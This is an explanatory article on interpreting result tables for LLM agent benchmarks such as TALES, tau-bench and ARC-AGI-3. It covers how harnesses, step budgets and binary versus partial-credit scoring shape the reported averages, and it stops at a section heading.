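# Reading result tables for LLM agents tested in many environments, and why a plain average misleads

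## What a per-environment result table records

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text. An LLM agent uses such a model to act within another system. The model reads a description of the current situation, writes an action, reads the result, and repeats this until it finishes the task or reaches the step limit. Researchers test agents in environments such as text adventures, web shops, command-line shells and simulated customer-service desks. A benchmark suite combines several of these environments, and researchers usually report the results in a table with one row per model, one column per environment and a final column for the overall average. The average is easy to quote, but its meaning depends on how the other numbers were produced.

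An *agent* is a model together with its *harness*, the software around it. The harness, which many papers call the scaffold, consists of the prompt, the tools, the memory and the code that turns the model's text into actions. An *environment* is the simulated or real system in which the agent acts step by step. A *task* is one problem inside an environment, such as a single recipe in a cooking game, and an environment may have one task or hundreds. An *episode* is one attempt by one agent at one task. Both the environment and the model's output can vary by chance, so researchers usually repeat a task under several *seeds*, numbers that fix the random choices. The *step budget* is the maximum number of actions in an episode. The *reward* is the credit the environment gives for what the agent achieved.

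A large current example is the Text Adventure Learning Environment Suite. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *TALES*, collected 122 text adventures, games in which the player reads a description of a place, types a short command and reads what happens next. The games come from five families, or frameworks, and each framework fills one column:

- TextWorld has 10 computer-generated cooking games.
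- TextWorldExpress has 16 tasks in a faster engine that is fussier about wording. Nine of them are versions of Simon Says, where the agent only has to repeat commands in order.
- ALFWorld has 12 household chores, such as heating an object and putting it in its place.
- ScienceWorld has 30 elementary-school science tasks.
- Jericho has 54 games that people wrote for other people to enjoy, the *Zork* series among them.

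Cui and colleagues ran 76 model configurations through the suite with a limit of 100 steps and, usually, five seeds per task. Each configuration has its own row, so one model can fill several. OpenAI's o3 has three, for low, medium and high reasoning effort, with overall scores of 54.8, 58.7 and 58.0. Here are four rows, with the number of tasks above each column. The first three models ran with "thinking" switched on, so they generated reasoning before answering.

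| Configuration | TextWorld (10) | TextWorldExpress (16) | ALFWorld (12) | ScienceWorld (30) | Jericho (54) | TALES score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.0 | 96.8 | 100.0 | 95.0 | 22.2 | 63.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 98.7 | 81.9 | 100.0 | 94.6 | 14.5 | 58.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 99.5 | 89.8 | 91.7 | 90.2 | 16.1 | 58.2 |
| GPT-4o (without thinking) | 83.6 | 80.6 | 56.7 | 61.4 | 5.6 | 40.6 |

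Some rows in the published table are based on fewer seeds or environments than others. Claude Fable 5 leads the table with 64.2, but that score comes from a single seed. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 have a Jericho score and four blanks because Cui and colleagues tested them only on Jericho, in runs of up to 500 steps, so neither has an overall average.

### From one episode to the overall average

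GPT-5.6 Terra scored 100 in nine of the ten TextWorld games. A lower score in the other, Cooking Level 10, brought its average down to 98.7.

Write $x_{ijkr}$ for the score of model $i$ in environment $j$, on task $k$, in episode $r$. In TALES this is the highest score the agent reached, as a percentage of the game's maximum. Averaging over the $R$ episodes gives a task mean, and averaging the task means over the $K_j$ tasks of the environment gives the cell:

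$$t_{ijk} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} x_{ijkr}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{1}{K_j}\sum_{k=1}^{K_j} t_{ijk}.$$

The task mean on Cooking Level 10 is 87.3. Cui and colleagues report the spread across seeds but not the scores of individual episodes. Four episodes at 100 and one at 36.4 would produce both the mean and the spread. The agent therefore more likely succeeded fully four times and failed badly once than nearly finished the recipe every time, in which case no episode scored close to 87.3.

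The other nine games stand at 100, so the cell is (9 × 100 + 87.3) / 10 = 98.7. The row is the list of five cells: 98.7, 81.9, 100.0, 94.6, 14.5. The overall average then attaches a weight $w_j$ to each column, with the weights summing to 1:

$$A_i = \sum_j w_j\, s_{ij}.$$

TALES counts every task equally, so each framework's weight in the average is its share of the 122 tasks. For GPT-5.6 Terra, this gives (10 × 98.7 + 16 × 81.9 + 12 × 100 + 30 × 94.6 + 54 × 14.5) / 122, or 58.35, which matches the printed 58.4 up to rounding. Jericho has 44% of the weight and TextWorld has 8%. Weighting the five frameworks equally instead can rank the models in a different order.

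The one bad episode fell 63.6 points short of a perfect score. That shortfall lowers the task mean by 12.7 points, the cell by 1.3 and the overall average by 0.1.

A single cell can also weight some games more heavily than others. Nine of the sixteen TextWorldExpress tasks are variants of Simon Says, so the column mostly measures how well an agent repeats instructions in order, rather than how well it explores and plans in text worlds.

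### How the columns differ

Every cell in the TALES table holds a score from 0 to 100, which makes the columns look more alike than they are. Other suites use different units in different columns. AgentBench, an early suite of eight environments, reports success rates alongside an F1 score (a measure of overlap with the correct answers), rewards and game progress.

The fewer tasks a column covers, the more one task can change its score. Passing rather than failing one ALFWorld chore in all five episodes changes the cell by 8.3 points, while one Jericho game can change its cell by at most 1.9. Epoch AI's page on *BALROG*, a suite of games for testing language models, lists 40 tasks for the puzzle game Baba Is AI, 5 for BabyAI and 3 for TextWorld, with between 5 and 25 runs per task.

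The environments in a table's columns also differ in how many steps a solution takes. Cui and colleagues report the average length of a walkthrough, a known command sequence for playing a game: 5.8 steps in ALFWorld, 13.7 in TextWorld, 33.1 in TextWorldExpress, 41.7 in ScienceWorld and 87.2 in Jericho. The limit is 100 steps in all five, so an agent has about seventeen times the steps of the average walkthrough in ALFWorld but almost no spare steps in Jericho.

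ALFWorld gives a reward of 1 only when the agent completes a chore, while the other four frameworks award points along the way. ALFWorld is also the only one of the five that doesn't explain why an action failed, so an agent there gets less information from its mistakes.

The bottom of the scale also differs between environments. Eight of the weakest configurations score 2.3 or 2.4 in ScienceWorld, and all eight score 0 in ALFWorld. The ScienceWorld scores are so close together that they look like a floor, a little credit that an agent gets without making progress. A 2.3 in ScienceWorld may therefore represent the same performance as a 0 in ALFWorld.

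### A row describes a model and its harness

Each row is usually labeled with the name of a model, but its scores are for the whole agent, which includes the model and everything built around it.

Cui and colleagues tested this directly with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the TextWorld games, changing only the prompt to match the styles of other benchmarks and agent systems. With the plain TALES prompt, which asks for one short command at a time and mentions that the game has a `help` command, the model scored 18%. Prompts in the style of BALROG and of the agent system Intelligent Go-Explore add the general forms of command the game accepts, along with rules such as that cooking only works in the kitchen, and the model scored 28% with each. AgentBoard's style gives the command forms without the rules, and the score was 32%. The style of verl-agent, a training framework, lists the commands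 that will work at each step, and the score was 39%. With only ten games, the difference between 28% and 32% is weak evidence that one prompt is better than another, but the rise from 18% to 39% is much stronger evidence that the prompt affects the score.

Cui and colleagues regard giving the model a list of permitted actions as a leak, because finding out what a world permits is part of what they want to measure. Someone building a product would readily provide the list. The scores with and without it measure different things, so neither is the model's true TextWorld score, and a table that prints only one should state which it is.

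TALES aims to use one minimal harness for everything, but its harness still varies slightly. When Claude models released after Opus 4.6 played in plain text, they often failed to stop after a single command, wrote the game's replies themselves, and then treated the invented events as real. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.8 on Jericho, 478 of 1,100 responses did this, and the mean score on matched runs fell from 38.9% to 5.3%. Cui and colleagues therefore gave these models an action tool, a fixed channel for submitting one command. Claude Opus 5's row above comes from a run with this tool, while GPT-5.1's comes from a run without it. The exception is probably harmless, since Claude Opus 4.6 scored about the same with and without the tool, though that is evidence from only one model.

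*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports the same sensitivity in a small experiment on τ-bench, which simulates customer service. It tested three models with each of the four scaffolds that come with the benchmark, giving them one attempt at each of 15 retail tasks. Changing only the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score from 0.667 to 0.400, a difference of four tasks. Fifteen single attempts are weak evidence for any one score, but the same scaffold came last for all three models, which is harder to attribute to chance.

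Each cell lists a score under the model's name, but the score also depends on the prompt and the software used to run the test. *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes some of the mundane causes. If a model writes a tool call with a stray comma, a strict parser records a failure, while a lenient one repairs the call and continues. When a history outgrows the amount of text the model can take in at once, one harness drops the oldest entries and another summarises them. One function-calling benchmark uses a prompt of about 200 words that specifies only the output format, while a general-purpose harness uses some 2,000 words, including worked examples and a planning procedure.

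*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) writes an agent as $H_h[M_m]$, harness $h$ applied to model $m$, and crosses four general-purpose harnesses with several models on six benchmarks. The ranking of the harnesses changed with the model and with the benchmark, so a reader cannot correct for the harness by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, recommends reading every benchmark score as the outcome of a "model-harness pairing". In the notation above, the index $i$ stands for a model with its settings and its harness, whatever the row label is.

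One remedy is to hold the harness constant. Zhu, Sun and colleagues compare this to a wind tunnel, where engineers fix the air density, temperature and flow speed so that only the wing differs between runs. In *UniACE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), including several of the same authors, tried this on seven benchmarks. They kept each benchmark's tasks and success criteria and replaced the rest with one shared harness. Scores moved a long way in both directions. On AgentBench's database tasks, GPT-3.5-Turbo rose from 36.7% to 63.3%, apparently because structured tool calls prevented many parsing failures. On the retail tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 81.1% to 45.6%.

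The strangest result is a reversal on τ-bench's retail tasks. GPT-4o beat GPT-3.5-Turbo by 61.2% to 20.0% under the original harness, but GPT-3.5-Turbo won by 55.7% to 28.7% under the shared one. GPT-4o stayed ahead on the same benchmark's airline tasks. It seems unlikely that the older, weaker model is really better at retail tasks. Zhu, Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's wordier output may have delayed its tool calls or broken their format. If that is right, the retail scores under the shared harness reflect how well each model suits that harness. A common harness makes test conditions explicit and repeatable, which is all its designers promise, but it can still favour one model over another.

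*AgentCompass* (AgentCompass Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) separates the benchmark, the harness and the machine on which everything runs, so researchers can swap the harness. The team used it to run seven models on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software-repair tasks, with two harnesses. With Mini-SWE-agent, DeepSeek-V4-pro led Gemini 3.1 Pro by 50.0 to 39.3. With OpenHands, Gemini led by 45.7 to 41.8. The order of the two models also reversed between harnesses on a multilingual version of the benchmark, where changing only the harness raised Gemini's score from 44.0 to 63.0. Each score is a mean of three runs. Readers of a table that covered only one harness could not tell that the order reverses with the other.

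Large-scale reruns are expensive, and most of the existing evidence comes from runs that nobody will repeat. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) instead reconciles old records. It puts 923,158 results from 30 benchmarks into one format, covering 343 models and 221 scaffolds in 745 combinations. Each record links a result to its model, scaffold, environment and task, and to the checks that decided whether the attempt succeeded. The benchmarks vary in size; RE-Bench contributes 5 tasks and SWE-bench 1,500. A script judges some attempts, while a second language model or a human judges others, and the rule for combining several checks into one verdict also varies. Different patterns of checks can produce the same verdict, so the corpus keeps the individual checks wherever they exist, because they can't be recovered from the final score. The corpus can't fill in missing runs, so if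 a model has only been tested on a benchmark with one scaffold, the records don't show how it would perform there with another.

### Three uses of the table

Comparing models within a column needs the fewest assumptions, because it doesn't depend on what a point means in other columns. GPT-5.1 scored 89.8 in TextWorldExpress and GPT-5.6 Terra scored 81.9, so GPT-5.1 did better on those sixteen tasks, with that harness and budget. This conclusion holds only if both models ran under the same conditions and the gap is larger than the variation between seeds.

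Profiling one model along its row requires more care. GPT-5.6 Terra scores 100.0 in ALFWorld and 14.5 in Jericho, but concluding that it is superb at chores and poor at interactive fiction would require a common scale for the two environments. All the models score low in Jericho, where the best result within 100 steps is GPT-6 Astra's 24.9, so most of the gap between Terra's two scores is due to the games. It is safer to compare each score with the others in its column. GPT-5.6 Terra is 8.3 points ahead of GPT-5.1 in ALFWorld and 7.9 points behind it in TextWorldExpress. Both comparisons hold without a common scale, but claiming that the lead outweighs the deficit would require one.

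Ranking models by their average requires a common scale and a set of weights, unless one model at least matches the other in every column. Claude Opus 5 equals or beats GPT-5.6 Terra in all five, so it has the higher average under any positive weights, however each column is scaled. More often, each model leads in some columns. GPT-5.1 leads GPT-5.6 Terra in three and trails in two. Multiplying each difference by the number of tasks gives GPT-5.6 Terra a lead of about 232 points in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld and a deficit of about 221 in the other three environments. The net lead of 11 points over 122 tasks puts it about a tenth of a point ahead on average. This calculation treats a point for household chores as equal to a point for interactive fiction. That equivalence comes from the decision to score every game out of 100 and count each game once, not from the games themselves.

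## How step budgets change the scores

TALES marks every game out of 100 and stops it after 100 steps, and both choices affect the scores. Researchers call stopping an episode early *truncation*. An agent that would have solved a puzzle on step 101 gets the same credit as one that would never have solved it. A cell therefore measures what an agent achieves within the step budget, which can be much less than it would with more steps.

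Let $g_t$ be the percentage of a game's points that the agent holds after step $t$. With a budget of $T$ steps, TALES gives the episode the highest value the agent reached:

$$x(T) = \max_{t \le T} g_t.$$

ALFWorld gives no partial credit, so $x(T)$ is 100 if the agent finishes the chore by step $T$ and 0 otherwise, and the table cell is the percentage of episodes finished by then. If the agent acts the same way whatever the limit, a larger $T$ can raise the score or leave it unchanged but can't lower it. The published cell gives the score for only one value of $T$.

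### One limit, five frameworks

A limit of 100 steps looks like enough for ALFWorld, where the average walkthrough is 5.8 steps, but it is too short to complete the walkthrough in most Jericho games. The average of 87 steps given for Jericho is too low to be the full length of the solutions. Cui and colleagues also list how many points each game's walkthrough has earned at various steps. The walkthrough is still collecting points after step 100 in 33 of the 54 games, after step 300 in 17, and after step 500 in five. Those counts imply an average of at least 143 steps, so the 87 was probably an average of walkthroughs cut off at step 100.

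Averaging the game-by-game scores shows how much of Jericho the known solutions reach under each budget:

| Steps | 50 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walkthrough's Jericho score | 31.4 | 58.2 | 74.8 | 86.4 | 94.3 | 95.8 |

In the other four frameworks, the walkthroughs earn full marks within 100 steps. A player who followed every walkthrough perfectly would therefore score 100 in those four, 58.2 in Jericho and 81.5 overall. Claude Opus 5's overall score of 63.9 is 36.1 points below 100, but 17.6 points below that player's score.

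The step limit also affects some games in the Jericho column more than others. The walkthrough for *Zork I* earns 29.1% of the points by step 100 and takes between 300 and 400 steps to earn them all. The walkthrough for *Detective* reaches the full score by step 50. An agent with 29% in both games at step 100 has kept pace with the walkthrough in *Zork I* but done badly in *Detective*.

Cui and colleagues chose a limit of 100 steps so that agents in the easier frameworks could make mistakes and recover, but an agent acting at random would not have enough time to succeed by luck. To serve both purposes equally well in every framework, the limit would have to be different in each one.

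### Jericho at 500 steps

Cui and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 a limit of 500 steps in every Jericho game, with five seeds and the highest reasoning effort. The scores at 100 steps come from the same runs.

| | Score at 100 | Score at 500 | Points behind walkthrough (100 → 500) | Share of walkthrough's score (100 → 500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walkthrough | 58.2 | 95.8 | – | – |
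| GPT-6 Astra | 24.9 | 66.9 | 33.3 → 28.9 | 43% → 70% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20.0 | 57.0 | 38.2 → 38.8 | 34% → 59% |

With five times the step budget, GPT-6 Astra goes from 24.9% of Jericho's points to 66.9%. The same increase would add 18.6 points to a model's overall average, about three times the gap between first and tenth place.

Whether the agents caught up with the walkthrough depends on the measure. In points, GPT-6 Astra stayed between 29 and 33 behind at every budget from 100 to 500 steps, and Claude Opus 5.5 ended almost exactly as far behind as it was at step 100. As a share of the walkthrough's score, both improved a great deal, mostly because the walkthrough's score rose from 58.2 to 95.8, making the same gap a smaller fraction of it. If GPT-6 Astra had stayed exactly 33.3 points behind, its share would still have risen from 43% to 65%. The comparison between the two models also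 depends on the measure. GPT-6 Astra's lead grew from 4.9 points to 9.9, while the ratio of its score to Claude Opus 5.5's fell from 1.25 to 1.17.

The step limit can explain much of GPT-6 Astra's shortfall at 100 steps but little of its shortfall at 500. At 100 steps the model is 75.1 points short of full marks, and the walkthrough is 41.8 points short. At 500 steps the model is 33.1 points short, and the walkthrough is only 4.2 points short. The results for individual games also support this. In 29 games GPT-6 Astra never reached the maximum score in any of its five runs, although the walkthrough reaches it within 500 steps in 21 of the 29. Cui and colleagues attribute 76% of the gap between the model and the walkthrough to these games.

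Cui and colleagues give the Jericho walkthrough its own row in the published table instead of dividing each model's score by what the walkthrough has earned at the same step. They had two reasons. First, dividing would make scores at different budgets hard to compare, because 43% and 70% would be percentages of different totals, whereas 24.9 and 66.9 are both percentages of all the points in the games. Second, the walkthrough's score at a given step is only a lower bound on what a player could have by then. People write walkthroughs to finish a game, and the quickest way to finish may earn nothing for a long time. In four Jericho games the walkthrough has no points at step 50 and all of them at step 100, so dividing by its score at step 50 would be dividing by zero.

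The long runs also change what the Jericho column measures. The games are old and well documented, and GPT-6 Astra's reasoning summary for the first step of *Zork I* includes "I know the classic walkthrough". Earlier models had also memorized parts of solutions, but they tended to fall into loops after the first death or unexpected event. Cui and colleagues think GPT-6 Astra differs mainly in that it recovers and continues the memorized sequence. If so, some of its 42-point gain comes from having enough steps to carry out a memorized solution, and the gain might be smaller on a newly written game.

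### Telling whether a limit matters

A step limit binds when raising it would change the scores. The quickest way to check is to measure the share of episodes that reach the limit unfinished. Cui and colleagues did this for ten strong models in Jericho. The five models with thinking on reached step 100 without finishing the game in 96.4% of episodes, and the five with thinking off did so in 99.2%. Some of this is unavoidable, because even a player following the walkthrough would not have finished by step 100 in 61% of the games.

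At the other extreme, *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) sets a turn limit that agents almost never reach. It has 307 household tasks with hidden restrictions, such as a missing iron or a user who dislikes high heat. The agent proposes a plan, learns which restrictions it has broken, and tries again, for up to 20 turns. The ten models tested averaged between 4.5 and 6.4 turns, and only GPT-5 ever reached the limit, on one task, so a limit of 30 would have given practically the same table.

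Besides its 20-turn limit, AdaPlanBench ends an episode, and counts it as a failure, when the agent spends two turns in a row breaking old restrictions but no new ones. On average, 17.9% of episodes ended this way. Liu and colleagues argue that allowing more turns would mostly make these episodes longer, because the agent is repeating itself. They may well be right, but this rule, rather than the 20-turn limit, is the one that could be lowering models' scores.

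The share of episodes that reach the step limit can also exaggerate how much the limit matters, because an agent may already be stuck by then. In one *Zork I* run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 40 points by step 71 and spent its remaining actions revisiting places and retrying things that hadn't worked. Across Jericho, thinking models gained points during their last 25 actions in 33.6% of runs, and models without thinking in 19.5%. Most of the other runs had stalled, so more steps would probably have added little to their scores.

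The better check is to run the same agents with two budgets. Cui and colleagues did this with seven models, comparing 100 steps with 300 on a single seed. Several of the strongest models gained in Jericho, by up to 16.4%, while gains in the other four frameworks were minimal. Measures of how a model's runs developed in those four easier frameworks partly predicted which models would gain. They ranked the seven by later gain with a rank correlation of up to 0.93, where 1 means an identical order. With seven models and no ties, 0.93 means that two pairs of neighbours are swapped. Models that repeated failed actions more often tended to gain less, with a correlation of −0.82. The 0.93 is the best result among several measures and rests on only seven models, so it probably overstates how well the method works. The method can still help choose which models to test with the larger budget, without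 running them all for longer.

The effect of a larger step budget differs between benchmarks. *EpiBench* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 102 research episodes, in which the agent answers a series of questions by finding papers and reading their figures and tables. An episode succeeds only if every answer is right, so running out of steps on one question can fail the whole episode. *EpiBench* allowed 5, 10 or 15 tool calls per question. Going from 5 to 10 raised the success rate of the models it tried and sharply reduced failures from hitting the limit. Going from 10 to 15 changed little. At five calls, the limit had been stopping agents that were making progress. By ten, most of the remaining failures had other causes, such as misread figures or evidence that the agent found early and failed to use later.

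In WebShop, a simulated online shop, many agents hit the limit and gain very little from a higher one. An agent there searches and clicks until it buys something, and it earns between 0 and 1 depending on how well the product fits the request. Without a purchase it earns nothing. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, a study of how models represent the value of their options, doubled the usual limit of 15 steps on 1,502 tasks:

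| Model | Reward (15 → 30 steps) | Episodes with a purchase | Mean steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.509 → 0.517 | 76.0% → 78.0% | 6.6 → 9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.293 → 0.297 | 51.5% → 52.8% | 7.0 → 11.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.250 → 0.284 | 41.0% → 46.9% | 10.9 → 19.4 |

Doubling the step limit to 30 can add at most 15 steps to any episode. GPT-OSS-20B's mean number of steps rose by 8.5, so at least 57% of its episodes ran past step 15. Its purchase rate rose by only 5.9 percentage points. The models always chose their most probable output, so the first 15 steps were probably the same in both runs. If so, at most about one in ten of the continued episodes ended in a purchase. Many of the others got stuck alternating between the same two actions, and the share of episodes with this pattern rose from 36% to 53%.

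Luo and colleagues ran this test to see whether the step limit explained why the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored far below the 7-billion-parameter one. The limit was a plausible cause because the larger model often browsed for so long that it never bought anything. Doubling the limit closed almost none of the gap.

### Scores as a function of the budget

Two budgets give two points on the curve of score against step budget, and a few more are enough to draw it. In TALES, getting those extra points takes relatively little compute. The standard prompt doesn't mention a step limit, so a 500-step run also supplies the score at every smaller budget. The software can also replay a saved run and return control to the model at the last step, so extending a run from 100 to 500 steps requires only 400 new steps.

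Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, plot a curve they call Pass@T. For each turn limit $T$, the agent gets eight independent attempts at a task, and the task counts as solved if at least one succeeds:

$$\text{Pass@}T = \Pr\big[\text{at least one of 8 attempts succeeds within } T \text{ turns}\big].$$

These numbers are higher than ordinary success rates because an agent that solves a task in 10% of its attempts has a 57% chance of solving it at least once in eight. Here the prompt also gives the agent the turn limit and the number of turns left, and an agent told it has three turns may play differently from one told it has ten. Each point on the curve therefore needs its own runs.

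The study compares models before and after reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful episodes. On a programming benchmark with up to ten turns, where each turn is a complete program followed by test results, Qwen3-8B solved these percentages of tasks:

| Version of the model | 25% of turns | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.8 | 51.6 | 54.6 | 56.8 |
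| Trained with the full budget | 31.5 | 54.5 | 60.8 | 66.5 |
| Trained with varied budgets | 45.5 | 59.8 | 64.6 | 66.8 |

Training at the full budget raises the model's score by 9.7 points when it is tested with all ten turns, but lowers it by 11.3 points when it is tested with a quarter of them. A table showing only one of these budgets would be accurate, but readers would draw opposite conclusions about whether the training worked depending on which one they saw. On three other benchmarks, covering grid navigation, tool use and database queries, the trained model also goes from worse than the original to better between a quarter and half of the budget, though at a quarter it trails by only one to three points.

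Tight step limits make tasks impossible in Jericho. To check whether this also happens in other environments, Zhu, Jin and colleagues calculated the best possible score at each budget. For the navigation game they used the length of the shortest path, which gives an exact ceiling, unlike a Jericho walkthrough. In the programming benchmark, an agent could in principle submit a correct program on its first turn, so the ceiling is 100% at every budget and can't explain the reversal.

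Their explanation is that this kind of training mostly teaches the model to recover from mistakes. They compared the quality of a smaller Qwen3 model's next action before and after training, in identical situations. In the programming tasks, the trained version did better in only 46.8% of situations, but in 67.3% of those where the previous step had been a mistake. Recovery requires extra turns, so the benefit appears only when the agent has enough turns left.

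The bottom two rows of the table are nearly tied at the full budget, at 66.5 and 66.8, but 14 points apart at a quarter of it. The only difference is that one row used training with varied budgets, which set a random turn limit for each task. Someone choosing a model for a product that allows three attempts would want to know about the 14-point gap, but tables usually report only the full-budget score.

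### ARC-AGI-3 puts the budget into the score

With a limit of 100 steps, most benchmarks score success on step 99 the same as success on step 6, and give no credit for success on step 101. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) avoids this sudden drop by making the number of actions part of the score. Its environments are small puzzle games on a coloured grid, each with several levels and no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal.

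Ten members of the public try each environment. For each level, the baseline $h$ is the action count of the upper-median person among those who completed it, for example the third best of five. An agent that completes the level in $a$ actions scores

$$S = \min\!\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^{2}.$$

If the baseline is 10 actions, an agent that takes 10 gets 100%, one that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 would get 1%. The limit of 1.15 stops an agent that finds a two-action exploit from dominating the average. The paper's text gives the maximum score for a level as 115%, but the formula squares the 1.15, which allows about 132%.

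Later levels count for more. In an environment with five levels, level $l$ has weight $l/15$, so the first level counts for 6.7% of the environment score and the last for a third. The environment score also can't exceed the total weight of the completed levels. If an agent completes the first three levels with scores of 100%, 25% and 100% but never finishes the fourth, its environment score is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 1) / 15, or 30%. If it had been much faster than the human baseline on all three, the formula would have given 53%, and the cap would have reduced that to 6/15, or 40%. The benchmark score is the mean of the environment scores.

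Running a leading model on the full set costs tens of thousands of dollars, so the ARC Prize Foundation stops an agent on any level after it has taken five times as many actions as the human baseline. This cutoff has little effect on scores because the scoring rule squares the ratio of human actions to agent actions. An agent that completed the level with its last permitted action would score $(1/5)^2$, or 4%, and any later completion would score less, so the cutoff lowers the level's score by at most about 4 percentage points. Without the square, it could lower the score by up to 20 points.

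The Foundation calls the effect on scores negligible, which is true for the level where the cutoff applies. But an agent has to complete the levels in order, so if the cutoff ends the whole environment, the agent also loses its chance at every later level. An agent might need six times the baseline to work out the rules on level 1 and then match people on the other four. Such a cutoff would reduce its score in that environment from 93.5% to 0, far more than a 4% loss. This kind of agent may be rare, because the first level is deliberately easy and the later ones are harder, but slow exploration followed by competent play is still a plausible way to approach a game without instructions.

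A low score on this scale can come from an agent that rarely completes a level or from one that always completes the first level but takes many actions to do it. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best of the four models on its official list, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. In five-level environments, an agent could get that score by completing only the first level, either at human speed in about one environment out of 13 or in every environment with 3.7 times as many actions as the baseline.

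### What counts as a step

A limit of 20 steps is hard to interpret unless you know what counts as a step. In TALES, a step is one short command, such as `get lamp`. In AdaPlanBench it is a whole household plan, and in the programming benchmark above it is a whole program. ARC-AGI-3 counts each key press or click, but not reasoning, tool calls or anything else that doesn't affect the game. An agent could therefore write and run a simulation of the puzzle between two moves without using any of its budget. The same simulation would use up steps in a harness that counted every tool call.

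The harness can change the effective budget even when the step limit stays the same. If it lets the model send five commands at once and counts them as one step, the agent can send up to five times as many commands within the limit. Strict parsing shrinks the effective budget, because commands the game rejects still use up steps. In Jericho, 9.7% of the actions of models without thinking produced a parser error, compared with 6.9% for thinking models. A harness that repaired those commands would give both groups more usable steps, but the weaker group, the models without thinking, would gain more.

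Benchmarks also differ in what happens when an agent runs out of steps. TALES keeps the points the agent has already earned. EpiBench gives it one more response to summarise its findings and answer. In WebShop, an agent that has found the right product but hasn't yet clicked the purchase button gets no points. Running out of steps is therefore harsher in WebShop than in the other two, even with the same step limit.

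Like step limits, limits on tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), time or money cut episodes short, but the number of steps they allow differs between agents. Under a 200,000-token limit, an agent that uses 1,000 tokens per step gets 200 steps, and one that uses 5,000 gets 40. Similarly, a slow model gets fewer steps under a time limit, and an expensive one gets fewer under a spending limit. Such limits can be reasonable, since users pay for tokens and wait for answers, but the resulting scores reflect both skill and efficiency.

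The cost of an episode also grows faster than its step count if the harness sends the whole history back to the model at every step. If each step adds 100 tokens, the model reads about 0.5 million tokens over 100 steps and 12.5 million over 500. That is about 25 times as many tokens for five times the steps, although providers often charge less for repeated text. This helps explain why a suite with 76 configurations would use a 100-step budget and include 500-step runs for only two models.

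A token limit can also apply within a single step. Cui and colleagues restrict some models to 1,024 tokens of reasoning before each command and give others a general effort setting instead. DeepSeek-R1, a model built for long reasoning, scores 12.4 overall under this limit, below the 13.9 of the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The limit may be cutting off DeepSeek-R1's reasoning before it reaches a decision, or the model may be poor at these games. The table lists DeepSeek-R1 only with the limit, so readers can't tell which explanation is right.

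ARC-AGI-3 limits time for people and actions for models. Human testers had up to 30 minutes per environment, with a prompt to wrap up after 20, and could take as many actions as they liked. Reasoning between actions doesn't count towards the models' limit. The score compares the two groups by number of actions, which favours whoever can think longest before each move.

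## All-or-nothing success and partial credit

The reward rule determines how an agent's work is scored once the step budget ends the episode. ALFWorld uses an all-or-nothing rule, called a *binary reward*. Jericho gives a *progress score*, so an agent can score 30% in a game it never finishes. The same behaviour can get very different scores under the two rules, and the size of the difference depends on how good the agent is.

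### A task with five subgoals

Suppose a task has five subgoals and an agent achieves each one independently with probability $p$. Its average progress score is then $p$. It gets a binary reward only if it achieves all five, which happens with probability $p^5$.

| Chance of achieving each subgoal | Average progress | Full success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30% | 0.2% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 1% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 33% |
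| 0.9 | 90% | 59% |

With five subgoals, raising an agent's reliability on each subgoal by 0.1 adds ten points of progress whatever the starting level. The gain in success is less than one point when reliability rises from 0.3 to 0.4, but 26 points when it rises from 0.8 to 0.9. Binary scoring therefore shrinks differences among agents with reliability below about 0.67 and enlarges them among agents above it.

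The hidden differences are hard to recover by running more episodes. The expected number of successes in 100 episodes is 0.2 for the agent at 0.3 and one for the agent at 0.4, and there is a 28% chance that both score 0. The effect is stronger on longer tasks. An agent with a reliability of 0.9 completes 59% of tasks with five subgoals, 35% of those with ten and 6% of those with 27, even though the subgoals are no harder.

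All this assumes that the subgoals are independent, so that success on one doesn't change the chance of success on the others. Average progress doesn't depend on that assumption, but the full success rate does. An agent that completes every subgoal in 80% of its tasks and none in the rest has 80% progress and 80% success. An agent that misses exactly one of the five subgoals every time also has 80% progress, but its success rate is 0%.

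Real agents are usually closer to the first case. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) tests agents that operate a desktop computer on 108 long jobs, such as filing an expense claim, which average 27 checkpoints each. In June 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, had an average partial score of 54.8%. If it passed 27 independent checkpoints at that rate, it would complete about one job in 11 million, but it completed 20.6% of the jobs. Some jobs are presumably much easier than others, and one misunderstanding can make an agent fail several checkpoints at once.

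The subgoals are also not independent when each one is possible only after the one before. If $p$ is the chance of achieving the next subgoal, the chance of full success is still $p^5$, but average progress falls to $(p + p^2 + p^3 + p^4 + p^5)/5$, because an agent that fails one subgoal can't achieve any later ones. The agents at 0.3 and 0.4 then average 9% and 13%, so a progress score can also bring weak agents' scores close together, though less severely than a binary score does.

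### AgentBoard's progress rate

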